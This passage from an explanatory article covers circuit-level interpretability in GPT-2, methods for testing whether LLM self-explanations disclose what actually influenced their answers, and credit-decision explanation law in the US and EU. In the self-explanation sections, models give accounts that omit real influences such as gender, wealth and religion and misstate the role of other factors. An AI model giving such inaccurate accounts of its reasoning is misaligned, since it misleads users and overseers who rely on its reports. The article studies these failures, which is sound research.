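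Reproducing the neuron's effects would take roughly as many paths as neurons. Liu and colleagues report that the fraction of paths needed was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of neurons needed, but the neuron has 128 times as many paths as there are neurons in either of the next two layers. The retina model gives a clearer example of a short explanation. At one moment, three of a cell's 256 paths reproduced, with a correlation of 0.95, the pattern of light the cell was responding to.

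### Different circuits for the same task

Even if a small circuit works, a different one may work just as well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, returned to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 and searched for circuits made of connections instead of whole heads. They set all connections outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

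This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both ranked the right name higher every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across the two. The circuits from twenty searches with the penalty used 7,382 different connections in total, and only eleven appeared in all twenty.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no single circuit. They argue that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. Their theoretical explanation is that a large network has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones will produce nearly the same output. If the margin is wide enough, the small differences between those outputs don't change the answer.

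However, the eleven shared connections should count for more than such a small number usually would. Each circuit contained about 3% of the possible connections, so twenty random circuits of that size would almost never all share even one. The eleven were also enough to choose the right name more than 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found that three of these eleven connections got 86.7% right on their own. Removing the three from the circuits they had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. They could find good circuits without these three connections only after splitting the task in two by the order of the names. For the task as a whole, the circuits seem to share a small core with many possible additions, rather than being unrelated.

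Chen and colleagues also removed the three connections from the full model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing them one at a time would have suggested that all three were safe to drop. The result is odd because the three connections form a chain, so removing one should already stop anything from passing along it. Chen and colleagues do not explain why removing a second connection matters so much.

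The attention head in this chain appears to be one of the negative heads that Wang and colleagues found, which suppress the names they attend to. This could explain how such a small circuit succeeds. The wrong name appears twice in the sentence, so a head that suppresses every name would suppress the wrong one more. The circuit would then prefer the right name without copying it, whereas the name movers do copy it. A circuit's getting the right answer in isolation is therefore weak evidence that the full model gets it the same way.

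A stricter test of faithfulness also makes the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues used another search method with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when circuits only had to choose correctly between the two names, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues think the second goal keeps connections that have little to do with the task. But it also excludes circuits that choose the right name while otherwise behaving unlike the model, as a faithful explanation should.

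## Which influences a language model should mention when it explains itself

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer ask the model rather than trace its circuits. The model's account of why it answered as it did, called a self-explanation, leaves out most of what was in the prompt. Many of these omissions are harmless, and researchers have devised several tests to find the ones that aren't.

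### Insert a word and see whether the explanation mentions it

The counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, works like this:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a word into the question and ask again in a fresh conversation.
3. If the answer changes, count the word as an influence.
4. Check whether the explanation of the new answer mentions the word.

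*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model reads that an older man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and must decide whether this implies that the man is outdoors. It gives a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle the question. When "building" is changed to "greyish building", it gives 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors. Its explanation is that he is sweeping the ground, with no mention of the word "greyish".

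The explanation leaves out "greyish" and misrepresents the role of the sweeping. Before the word was inserted, the model wrote that the man might be sweeping inside a building. Afterwards, it cited the same sweeping as proof that he is outdoors, so a reader would overestimate how much the sweeping affected the answer. The new answer matches the dataset's label, so checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

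The test's score is the share of answer-changing words that appear in the explanations. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation, but the reader then can't tell which words mattered.

### Penalising mentions of words that didn't matter

The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) fixes this by also counting the insertions that had little effect. For insertion i, let Mᵢ be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't, and let Iᵢ be the word's influence. With M̄ and Ī as the averages,

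CCT = Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)(Iᵢ − Ī) / √( Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)² × Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)² )

Influence here is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities, which comes to 0.94 for "greyish". The binary version, phi-CCT, uses the same formula but sets Iᵢ to 1 if the model's top answer changed and 0 otherwise. It needs only the model's text, so it works for commercial models that don't return probabilities. Across the settings that Siegel and colleagues tried, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT, while the original test accounted for 9%.

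A model that mentions every word, or mentions words at random, can't expect a score above zero on either version. But both depend on how often insertions matter. Let h be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, f the share of other words they mention, and k the number of influential words divided by the number of others. Then

phi-CCT = √k × (h − f) / √( (kh + f) × (k(1 − h) + 1 − f) )

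Suppose one model explains itself at length and another briefly.

| Style | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | phi-CCT if half of insertions matter | phi-CCT if 1.4% matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Brief | 30% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The long explanations score higher in one column and lower in the other, although neither model has changed. The 1.4% figure is realistic, since random insertions changed the Qwen model's answer that often on one of the study's three datasets. When influential words are this rare, a few unnecessary mentions lower the phi-CCT score more than leaving out most of the influential words does.

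F-AUROC avoids this by testing explanations at several lengths. Siegel and colleagues gave each model five versions of the instructions. Four asked for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and the fifth didn't mention length. Each version gave one point on a graph with f on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical. They added the points for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything, joined the outermost points, and measured the area underneath. An area of 0.5 means that the model mentions influential words no more often than other words, and 1 means that at some length it mentions every influential word and no others. If the two rows above were two settings of one model, its F-AUROC would be 0.83 however rare the influential words were.

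### Seventy-five models and the question of scale

The study covered models from 13 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, of which 41 were trained to follow instructions and 34 were not. For each of three datasets of language and common-sense questions, it used 20,000 inserted adjectives and adverbs that remained after a language model discarded the 95% that sounded least natural. Within each family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC, and models that answered the questions more accurately scored higher on every measure. Training to follow instructions let people control the length of explanations but did not clearly improve the trade-off between brevity and coverage.

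Explanations are more likely to be faithful on common-sense questions. An accurate model probably relies on the same words as a person would, so an explanation written to please people will often be faithful too. Siegel and colleagues warn that their results could overestimate faithfulness if models mainly hide influences that people would disapprove of.

Other evidence on scale is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. Guiding models with rationales in the prompt produced smaller edits that were closer to the reasons people give, but these edits changed the decision less often. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a similar trade-off between edits that worked and edits that were small. By default, models proposed edits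 so large that they were bound to work, which gives little information about what the decision depended on.

### Comparing a concept's effect with how often the model mentions it

People ask whether qualifications, symptoms or gender influenced an answer, rather than a single inserted word, so *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested whole concepts. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

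Their method gives each concept in a question two numbers:

causal effect = average distance between the model's answers before and after someone changes or removes the concept

mention rate = share of explanations implying that the concept influenced the answer

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answer probabilities are identical. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two numbers across that question's concepts. A second language model finds the concepts and rewrites the questions, and the model under test answers each version 50 times.

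One medical question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and asks how to manage her condition long term. These are six of the nine concepts, with the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Concept | Causal effect | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival (alert and oriented) | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Age | 0.09 | 0% |
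| Vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |
| Her view of her own weight | 0.07 | 100% |
| Eating disorder | 0.04 | 100% |

Mental status has the largest effect of the nine concepts, but it never appears in the explanations. Matton and colleagues estimate the faithfulness at −0.27, though the 90% interval runs from −0.75 to 0.22. Leaving out mental status accounts for much of that score. A plain correlation is about −0.33 over all nine concepts and about +0.2 when mental status is excluded.

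The eating disorder may matter more than its low measured effect suggests, so always mentioning it in the explanations may not be the opposite mistake. Matton and colleagues point out that after someone deletes the word "anorexic", the model can still infer the disorder from the refused meals and the patient's view of her weight. This is another case of redundancy, which makes a low causal effect weaker evidence than a high one.

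GPT-3.5 had the highest overall score on both sets of questions, with 0.75 on social bias and 0.50 on medicine. The newer GPT-4o scored 0.56 and 0.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 and 0.30. With only 30 questions in each set, the intervals overlap a lot, so this is weak evidence against the trend that Siegel and colleagues found.

The scores also don't show what kinds of influence the models leave out. In one question, GPT-4o was asked which of two men at a bake sale, one rich and one on a low income, was "generally incompetent". It almost always declined to choose, answering that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, it often picked the man asking for help, so the mention of wealth was part of the reason it had declined, but its explanations never included this. GPT-3.5 more often left out a social bias, which may be worse for a user even though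 its score is better.

### Looking for influences nobody suspected

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for influences that models don't mention. One language model reads some of the input applications and suggests concepts that might affect decisions. For each concept, the procedure writes two versions of an application, one that emphasizes the concept and one that removes it, and compares the tested model's decisions on them. It reports a concept if the difference is statistically significant and the model's reasoning cites the concept in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

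In loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4, adding a sentence that said the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. As with the sweeping man, the omission affected what the model said about the other factors. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other.

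Across seven models, the procedure found known influences such as gender and race, and new ones such as fluency in Spanish. Most effects in the hiring task were between 3 and 5 percentage points. The 30% cut-off is lenient, because a concept still counts as mentioned even if a model leaves it out of its explanations for two-thirds of the changed decisions.

Smaller effects would be hard to find this way. The p-value reported for religion implies that roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs of decisions differed, in either direction. With that many differing pairs and twenty concepts to test, a concept would have to shift approvals by about 2.3 percentage points to be significant. Twenty influences of half a point each could add up to 10 points without any of them being detected.

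### Training a model to mention what mattered

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turns the binary test into a reward. During training, the model gets 1 point if it mentions an inserted factor that changed its decision or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 points otherwise. Suppose the model reads that Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and says that Jordan is being helpful. If inserting "secretly" makes the model say instead that Jordan wants to take credit, its explanation should mention the secrecy.

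Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B separately on random words and on hints about what the user believes, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Training raised the phi-CCT of the models' explanations from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on random words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 on hints. On datasets absent from training, it was as high as 0.691.

A different kind of training, which taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision, improved their answers to that question but not their explanations. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. (The paper gives exactly the same two figures for hints under both kinds of training, so one pair may be a slip.)

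The gains from training on random words carried over slightly to hints for Llama, with a phi-CCT of 0.178, but not for Qwen, and training on hints did not help with random words. The scores also depend on the data being balanced so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that mentions 83% of influential words and 17% of others scores 0.66 on such data, but would score 0.20 if only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer. Cheah and colleagues also determined which insertions were influential before training began. Training may then have changed the models' decisions by an amount they did not measure, so some of the improvement may not come from better disclosure.

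The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Copying from the prompt, the trick that defeats the original test, did not increase.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Another way to judge an explanation is to ask whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed five predictor models a question and another model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation. The score is

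normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so the gain is 33%.

The similar questions came from real records, such as those of two heart patients who differed in one or two features. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

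Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped people as well as language models acting as judges. On yes/no questions of general knowledge, explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 0.3 and a stronger judge's by about 0.15. The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted fairly well without them. The size of the benefit also depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

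An explanation can be useful even if it contains little information that only the model has. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Self-explanations were better for all five families, which suggests that they contain some information about the model's own decisions that other models lack, but explanations from other models provided most of the benefit.

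The averages also hide bad failures. Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

An explanation can apparently be reliable about the largest factor and still mislead readers about a smaller one. On breast cancer records, an explanation was 1.83 times as likely to mislead all the predictors when the second patient differed in whether she had received radiotherapy. A difference in the tumour's degree of malignancy, which influenced the models most, did not raise that likelihood.

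### The case against these tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. They give three main reasons.

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Siegel and colleagues dealt with this by always taking the model's most likely output, while Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of chance. For one Qwen model, someone who always knew its most likely answer could achieve a 77.8% gain in predicting its answers, compared with 35.6% from its explanations, so chance explains only part of the explanations' shortfall.

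Models also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. This is a more serious problem for the "greyish" example, because almost any adjective in that position might have changed the answer. If so, the colour was not the influence, and an explanation that cited it would also be misleading. Trying several other adjectives in the same place would help to show whether the colour mattered.

The third objection is that tests which change part of an input assume that the parts contribute independently. This assumption matters most for small factors, because that is where testing one factor at a time goes wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the input. For example, it may still predict a sentiment when no words expressing one remain.

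They would rather judge self-explanations by whether people can act on them, for instance as arguments that a doctor can weigh. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so a test of faithfulness is still needed.

### Influences that matter only together

Suppose a language model took over the lender's decisions and behaved exactly like the scorecard. It would still refuse the loan if any one of the twenty neighbourhood items were removed, so the binary test would count none of them as influential. An explanation would pass even if it left out all twenty, and would lose marks for listing them. The reward that Cheah and colleagues used would therefore train the model to leave them out.

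The version of the test based on probabilities is only a little better. With the earlier conversion from scores to probabilities, removing one neighbourhood item changes the chance of refusal by 3 percentage points, while removing debt changes it by 46. The test would record each neighbourhood item as a slight influence without adding them up.

Sometimes a test would pick out one item by chance. An applicant with thirteen of the neighbourhood items would score +0.05 and get the loan, and a fourteenth would lower the score to −0.10. The test would then require the explanation to mention the fourteenth item, but not the thirteen that had used up nearly all of the margin.

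Matton and colleagues recognise that changing one concept at a time can miss the effect of related concepts, and they plan to change several together. This would help explain their results for GPT-4o on the cheerleader question, where none of the nine concepts had an effect above 0.04. Either the remaining concepts made up for whichever one was removed, or the model could choose an answer without most of the patient's details. Only removing several concepts together could distinguish these explanations.

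Mayne and colleagues come closest to a joint test. They criticise single-concept tests for missing interactions, and their main results use pairs of cases that differ in up to two features. That is still too few for the lender example. If debt stays the same, at least seven neighbourhood items have to change to alter the lender's decision.

Their use of real records suggests a better test, however. A tester could choose pairs of applicants who match on everything an explanation mentions but differ in many things it leaves out. If the model often reaches different decisions for the two applicants in a pair, the explanation omits something important, even if no single difference matters on its own. The tester could then change half of the omitted factors at a time to find the group responsible. Suitable pairs may be scarce, though, when the omitted factors are correlated with the ones mentioned.

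Such a test would also need to recognise mentions differently. Siegel and colleagues, like Cheah and colleagues, search the explanation for the inserted word or a variant of it. By that standard, "information about your neighbourhood counted against you" doesn't mention local arrears rates or the age of the housing, although it covers both and is what the applicant needs to know. A tester would have to decide in advance which general descriptions count as mentioning which factors, and exclude descriptions as broad as "your personal circumstances", which covers the neighbourhood but from which the applicant would learn almost nothing.

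## What people need and what the law requires them to be told

Whether "information about your neighbourhood" adequately explains a loan refusal depends partly on how readers understand it and partly on what the law requires lenders to disclose. Experiments suggest that readers are bad at judging what an explanation leaves out.

### How much of a music recommender to explain

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested how much of a system an explanation should cover. They built a song recommender that chose artists by finding 15 people with similar tastes among about 200,000 users of a music website, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. Seventeen people with no background in computer science received explanations on paper and listened to up to eight recommended songs. After each song, they said why they thought the program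 had picked it.

The researchers varied how truthful each part of an explanation was (its soundness) and how much of the system the explanation described (its completeness).

| Soundness | Completeness | Reasons given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No |
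| High | Low | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | A rule with one feature | 15 | Yes |

The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements the person made about the program minus the incorrect ones. The four people whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness earned three of the top four scores. Most of the medium group scored among the lowest, although the researchers had expected that group to strike the best balance. People with highly complete explanations averaged 5.5 correct mentions of features and 4.6 incorrect ones, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for everyone else.

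Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. Their study, which they describe as qualitative, is weak evidence because each group had only four or five people. All four groups also saw every feature the program could use, so completeness did not refer to the number of factors listed.

The low-soundness group in the study saw the explanations that came closest to leaving out minor factors, with a one-feature rule standing in for 100 trees. That group had the second-highest average score for understanding but the three lowest ratings for trust. One participant couldn't see why the explanations kept citing loudness and nothing else. The participant could notice this because the same feature came up for several songs, whereas a loan applicant usually sees only one letter.

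People were also bad at telling whether an explanation was inaccurate or incomplete. Their separate ratings of accuracy and completeness, on a 21-point scale, differed by only 1.5 points on average. Even a complete list did not prevent mistakes. Every participant assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one compensates for the other, to counter this tendency to infer things that an explanation never stated. An applicant who reads only "refused because of debt" might infer that nothing else counted against them. A second sentence saying what would have happened without the neighbourhood items would correct that.

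### Causes that readers expect to see

Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh (2022), in *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, tested how people react when a cause is missing. They asked 72 people to explain everyday and scientific subjects, such as why volcanoes erupt. For eight subjects, they then drew a diagram of causes based on the scientific literature and made two shorter versions. One left out the cause people had mentioned most often (ageing, in the case of grey hair), and the other left out the cause they had mentioned least often (illness).

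In the first experiment, 150 people rated their trust in the diagrams from 0 to 6. Average trust was 4.27 for complete diagrams. It fell to 3.95 when the diagrams left out the most expected cause, and rose to 4.50 when they left out the least expected one.

Most of the lender's applicants probably expect income, debt and credit history to matter, but may never have thought about the age of the housing on their street. If the result carries over to credit decisions, omitting the neighbourhood would make the lender's letter more convincing even though it left out the largest negative influence. The study didn't test credit decisions, and its participants had no personal stake in the diagrams.

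People also didn't usually take an omission to mean that the cause was unimportant. When the researchers revealed the missing cause and asked why it had been left out, participants chose "unimportant" only 11.0% of the time for the least expected causes and 7.8% for the most expected. They more often thought that the subject was too complex, that experts disagreed, or that whoever drew the diagram didn't know about the cause. Someone who leaves out a factor because it is minor therefore can't count on readers to understand why.

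The second experiment, with 149 people, removed one step from a chain of causes and left the rest. This made no significant difference to any rating. Trust averaged 3.95 for complete diagrams, 3.90 without the first cause in a chain, and 3.94 without the last. The most common explanation for the missing step, chosen more than 40% of the time, was that the rest of the diagram implied it.

A lender could shorten its letter in the same way. The applicant's address determines the local arrears rate, which lowers the score. A letter that mentions the neighbourhood but not the arrears rate still describes this path, with one step left out. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that readers may have filled in the gaps only because the topics were familiar. Few people know how a credit score uses an address, so the letter should at least give examples.

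These ratings measure what people think of an explanation, not whether it helps them. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by two of them that measured people's decisions. People who saw complex causal diagrams made the same choices as people with no information, while diagrams that contained only the paths relevant to the question led to significantly better choices. This supports short explanations, but the researchers knew which paths were relevant, whereas a lender that keeps the three factors people expect can't be sure those are the relevant ones.

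### Principal reasons under US credit law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

As of August 2026, *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official comments on the rule, does not require a specific number of reasons, but advises that giving more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence"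 as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

The comments also describe two ways to pick the principal reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below that average. The lender may use another method if it produces substantially similar results.

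The comments in effect offer a choice of two reference values for measuring contributions. Suppose the lender in the running example chooses the first, and applicants who only just pass have the averages below.

| Factor | This applicant | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +3.0 | +0.5 | None |
| Debt | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Credit history | +1.0 | +1.2 | 0.2 |
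| Each neighbourhood item | −0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| All twenty neighbourhood items | −3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

If the lender ranks the neighbourhood items separately, the top four reasons are debt, credit history and any two of the twenty neighbourhood items. Those items are tied, so the lender could choose any of 190 pairs. If the lender gives only two reasons, the letter lists debt and credit history, which account for 0.7 of the applicant's 3.7-point shortfall. If the lender ranks the neighbourhood as one factor, the neighbourhood comes first, with six times the shortfall of debt.

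The original refusal letter would be wrong under either ranking, because it lists income as a reason when the applicant's income was well above average. Credit history is a borderline case because it added one point to the applicant's score, slightly less than it added for the average person who just passed. If that average were +1.0, credit history would drop off the list.

May the lender report the twenty items as one reason? Nothing in these comments rules it out, and "information about your neighbourhood" accurately describes things that the lender scored. But reasons also have to be specific, and the comments' own examples, such as "age of automobile", are narrower. The letter suggested earlier, which gives local arrears rates and the age of the housing as examples, would be easier to defend. (Whether a lender may score neighbourhoods at all is a separate question for anti-discrimination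 law.)

It is less clear whether the lender must report them as one reason. The ban on leaving out a principal reason applies to factors, and the comments don't settle whether twenty related inputs count as one factor or twenty. A lender that treats them as one has to disclose neighbourhood as a reason, while a lender that treats them as twenty can argue that each was too small to be a principal reason, even though together they changed the decision. Treating them as twenty follows the wording about factors "actually scored" quite closely, but it defeats the purpose of telling applicants why they were refused.

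### The limit on key factors for credit scores

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used in refusing credit, along with related information. The Dodd-Frank Act introduced this requirement, which took effect in July 2011 (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). According to the CFPB's comments, the related information includes up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the person's credit report.

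Four is a limit here, but only advice under Regulation B. Suppose the running example's score were a credit score of this kind. Twenty-one factors lowered it, and a list of four would contain debt and three neighbourhood items. Those three items account for 0.45 points, so the list would omit the other 2.55 points of the neighbourhood's effect. If the neighbourhood were counted as a single factor, the list would have two entries and include everything that lowered the score. In describing the limit, the CFPB does not explain how to count related measures, but the limit makes grouping more valuable because the lender has no room to list the items separately.

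A lender can't meet its duty under Regulation B by listing the key factors behind a credit score, because the score may be only one part of the lender's decision. If the lender refuses a loan because the applicant has overdue debts, the notice has to mention those debts. Disclosing that the lender obtained a credit report, or listing what lowered the score, isn't enough.

### The European right to an explanation

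The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would produce the same value. So that she could check these, the expert also wanted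 Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores it had calculated in the same way over a twelve-month period.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people should also understand how the company used the data.

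The judgment seems to allow the lender to describe the twenty neighbourhood items together, since listing every input and weight could make the explanation harder to understand. The applicant can also argue more strongly than under US law that the lender must mention the items in some form, because an address is personal data and the lender used it to look up all twenty. A letter that names only income, debt and credit history would not tell the applicant that the lender used their address this way.

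The purpose of the right supports the same conclusion, because the CJEU reasoned that people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. An applicant who doesn't know that their neighbourhood affected the score can't object to its use or point out that the lender has an old address. But the judgment doesn't clearly require the lender to report that the neighbourhood lowered the score by 3 points, or that the minor factors together were decisive.

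The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. If the lender varied the neighbourhood items one at a time, the refusal would stand, but a change of address could reverse it. An explanation that covered only the separate items would therefore hide the influence of the address.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. A lender therefore can't keep the neighbourhood items out of its explanation just by calling its scoring method secret.

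The right applies when the decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can't necessarily avoid it by buying the score from another company. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the CJEU treated the score itself as an automated decision if a business "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

### The main elements of a decision under the AI Act

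Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions people make with the help of an AI system, as well as automated ones. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, notes that assessing people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken".

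It is uncertain whether an applicant could rely on Article 86 in late 2026. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus moved Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, but the Act still became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

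Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that none of its systems will count as high-risk until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles the matter, the cautious course is to answer requests for an explanation. The GDPR right doesn't depend on this date.

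"Main elements" suits a grouped reason better than "factors actually scored", because an element of a decision needn't correspond to one model input. The lender may therefore reasonably describe the neighbourhood as one element. The phrase doesn't specify how many elements to give, how large each must be, or whether to judge related items separately or together. A natural reading would include anything that changed the decision, which covers the neighbourhood as a group. But a lender that considered only one input at a time could still conclude that the neighbourhood isn't a main element.

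### Short lists and grouped reasons

None of these provisions expressly states whether twenty related items count as one reason, so lenders have a choice. There are good arguments for keeping the list short. Regulators and courts on both sides of the Atlantic want explanations that people can understand, and the 2021 experiment found that adding causes can cancel the benefit of giving an explanation. Specific reasons are also easier to act on. "Debt" suggests something the applicant could change, but few people would change their address to get a loan.

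Grouped reasons can also be too vague to check. If the lender has recorded the wrong age for the local housing, an applicant who is given only "neighbourhood" as a reason cannot notice the error.

The main argument for disclosing groups of minor factors is that applicants may otherwise never learn what changed the decision. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment ties explanations to the ability to contest a decision, and people can't contest an influence they don't know about. Readers are unlikely to notice the omission, since leaving out an unexpected cause can make an explanation more convincing. Someone can also choose a short explanation to hide a decisive factor.

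The letter suggested earlier gives only two reasons, debt and the neighbourhood, so disclosing a group needn't make the list long. Kulesza and colleagues suggest presenting explanations in layers, so that people can start with the easiest part and open the rest if they want. The lender could put the group's total in the letter and list the twenty measures, with the values it used, on a second page. An applicant who found the wrong address or a mistaken arrears rate there could challenge that specific error.
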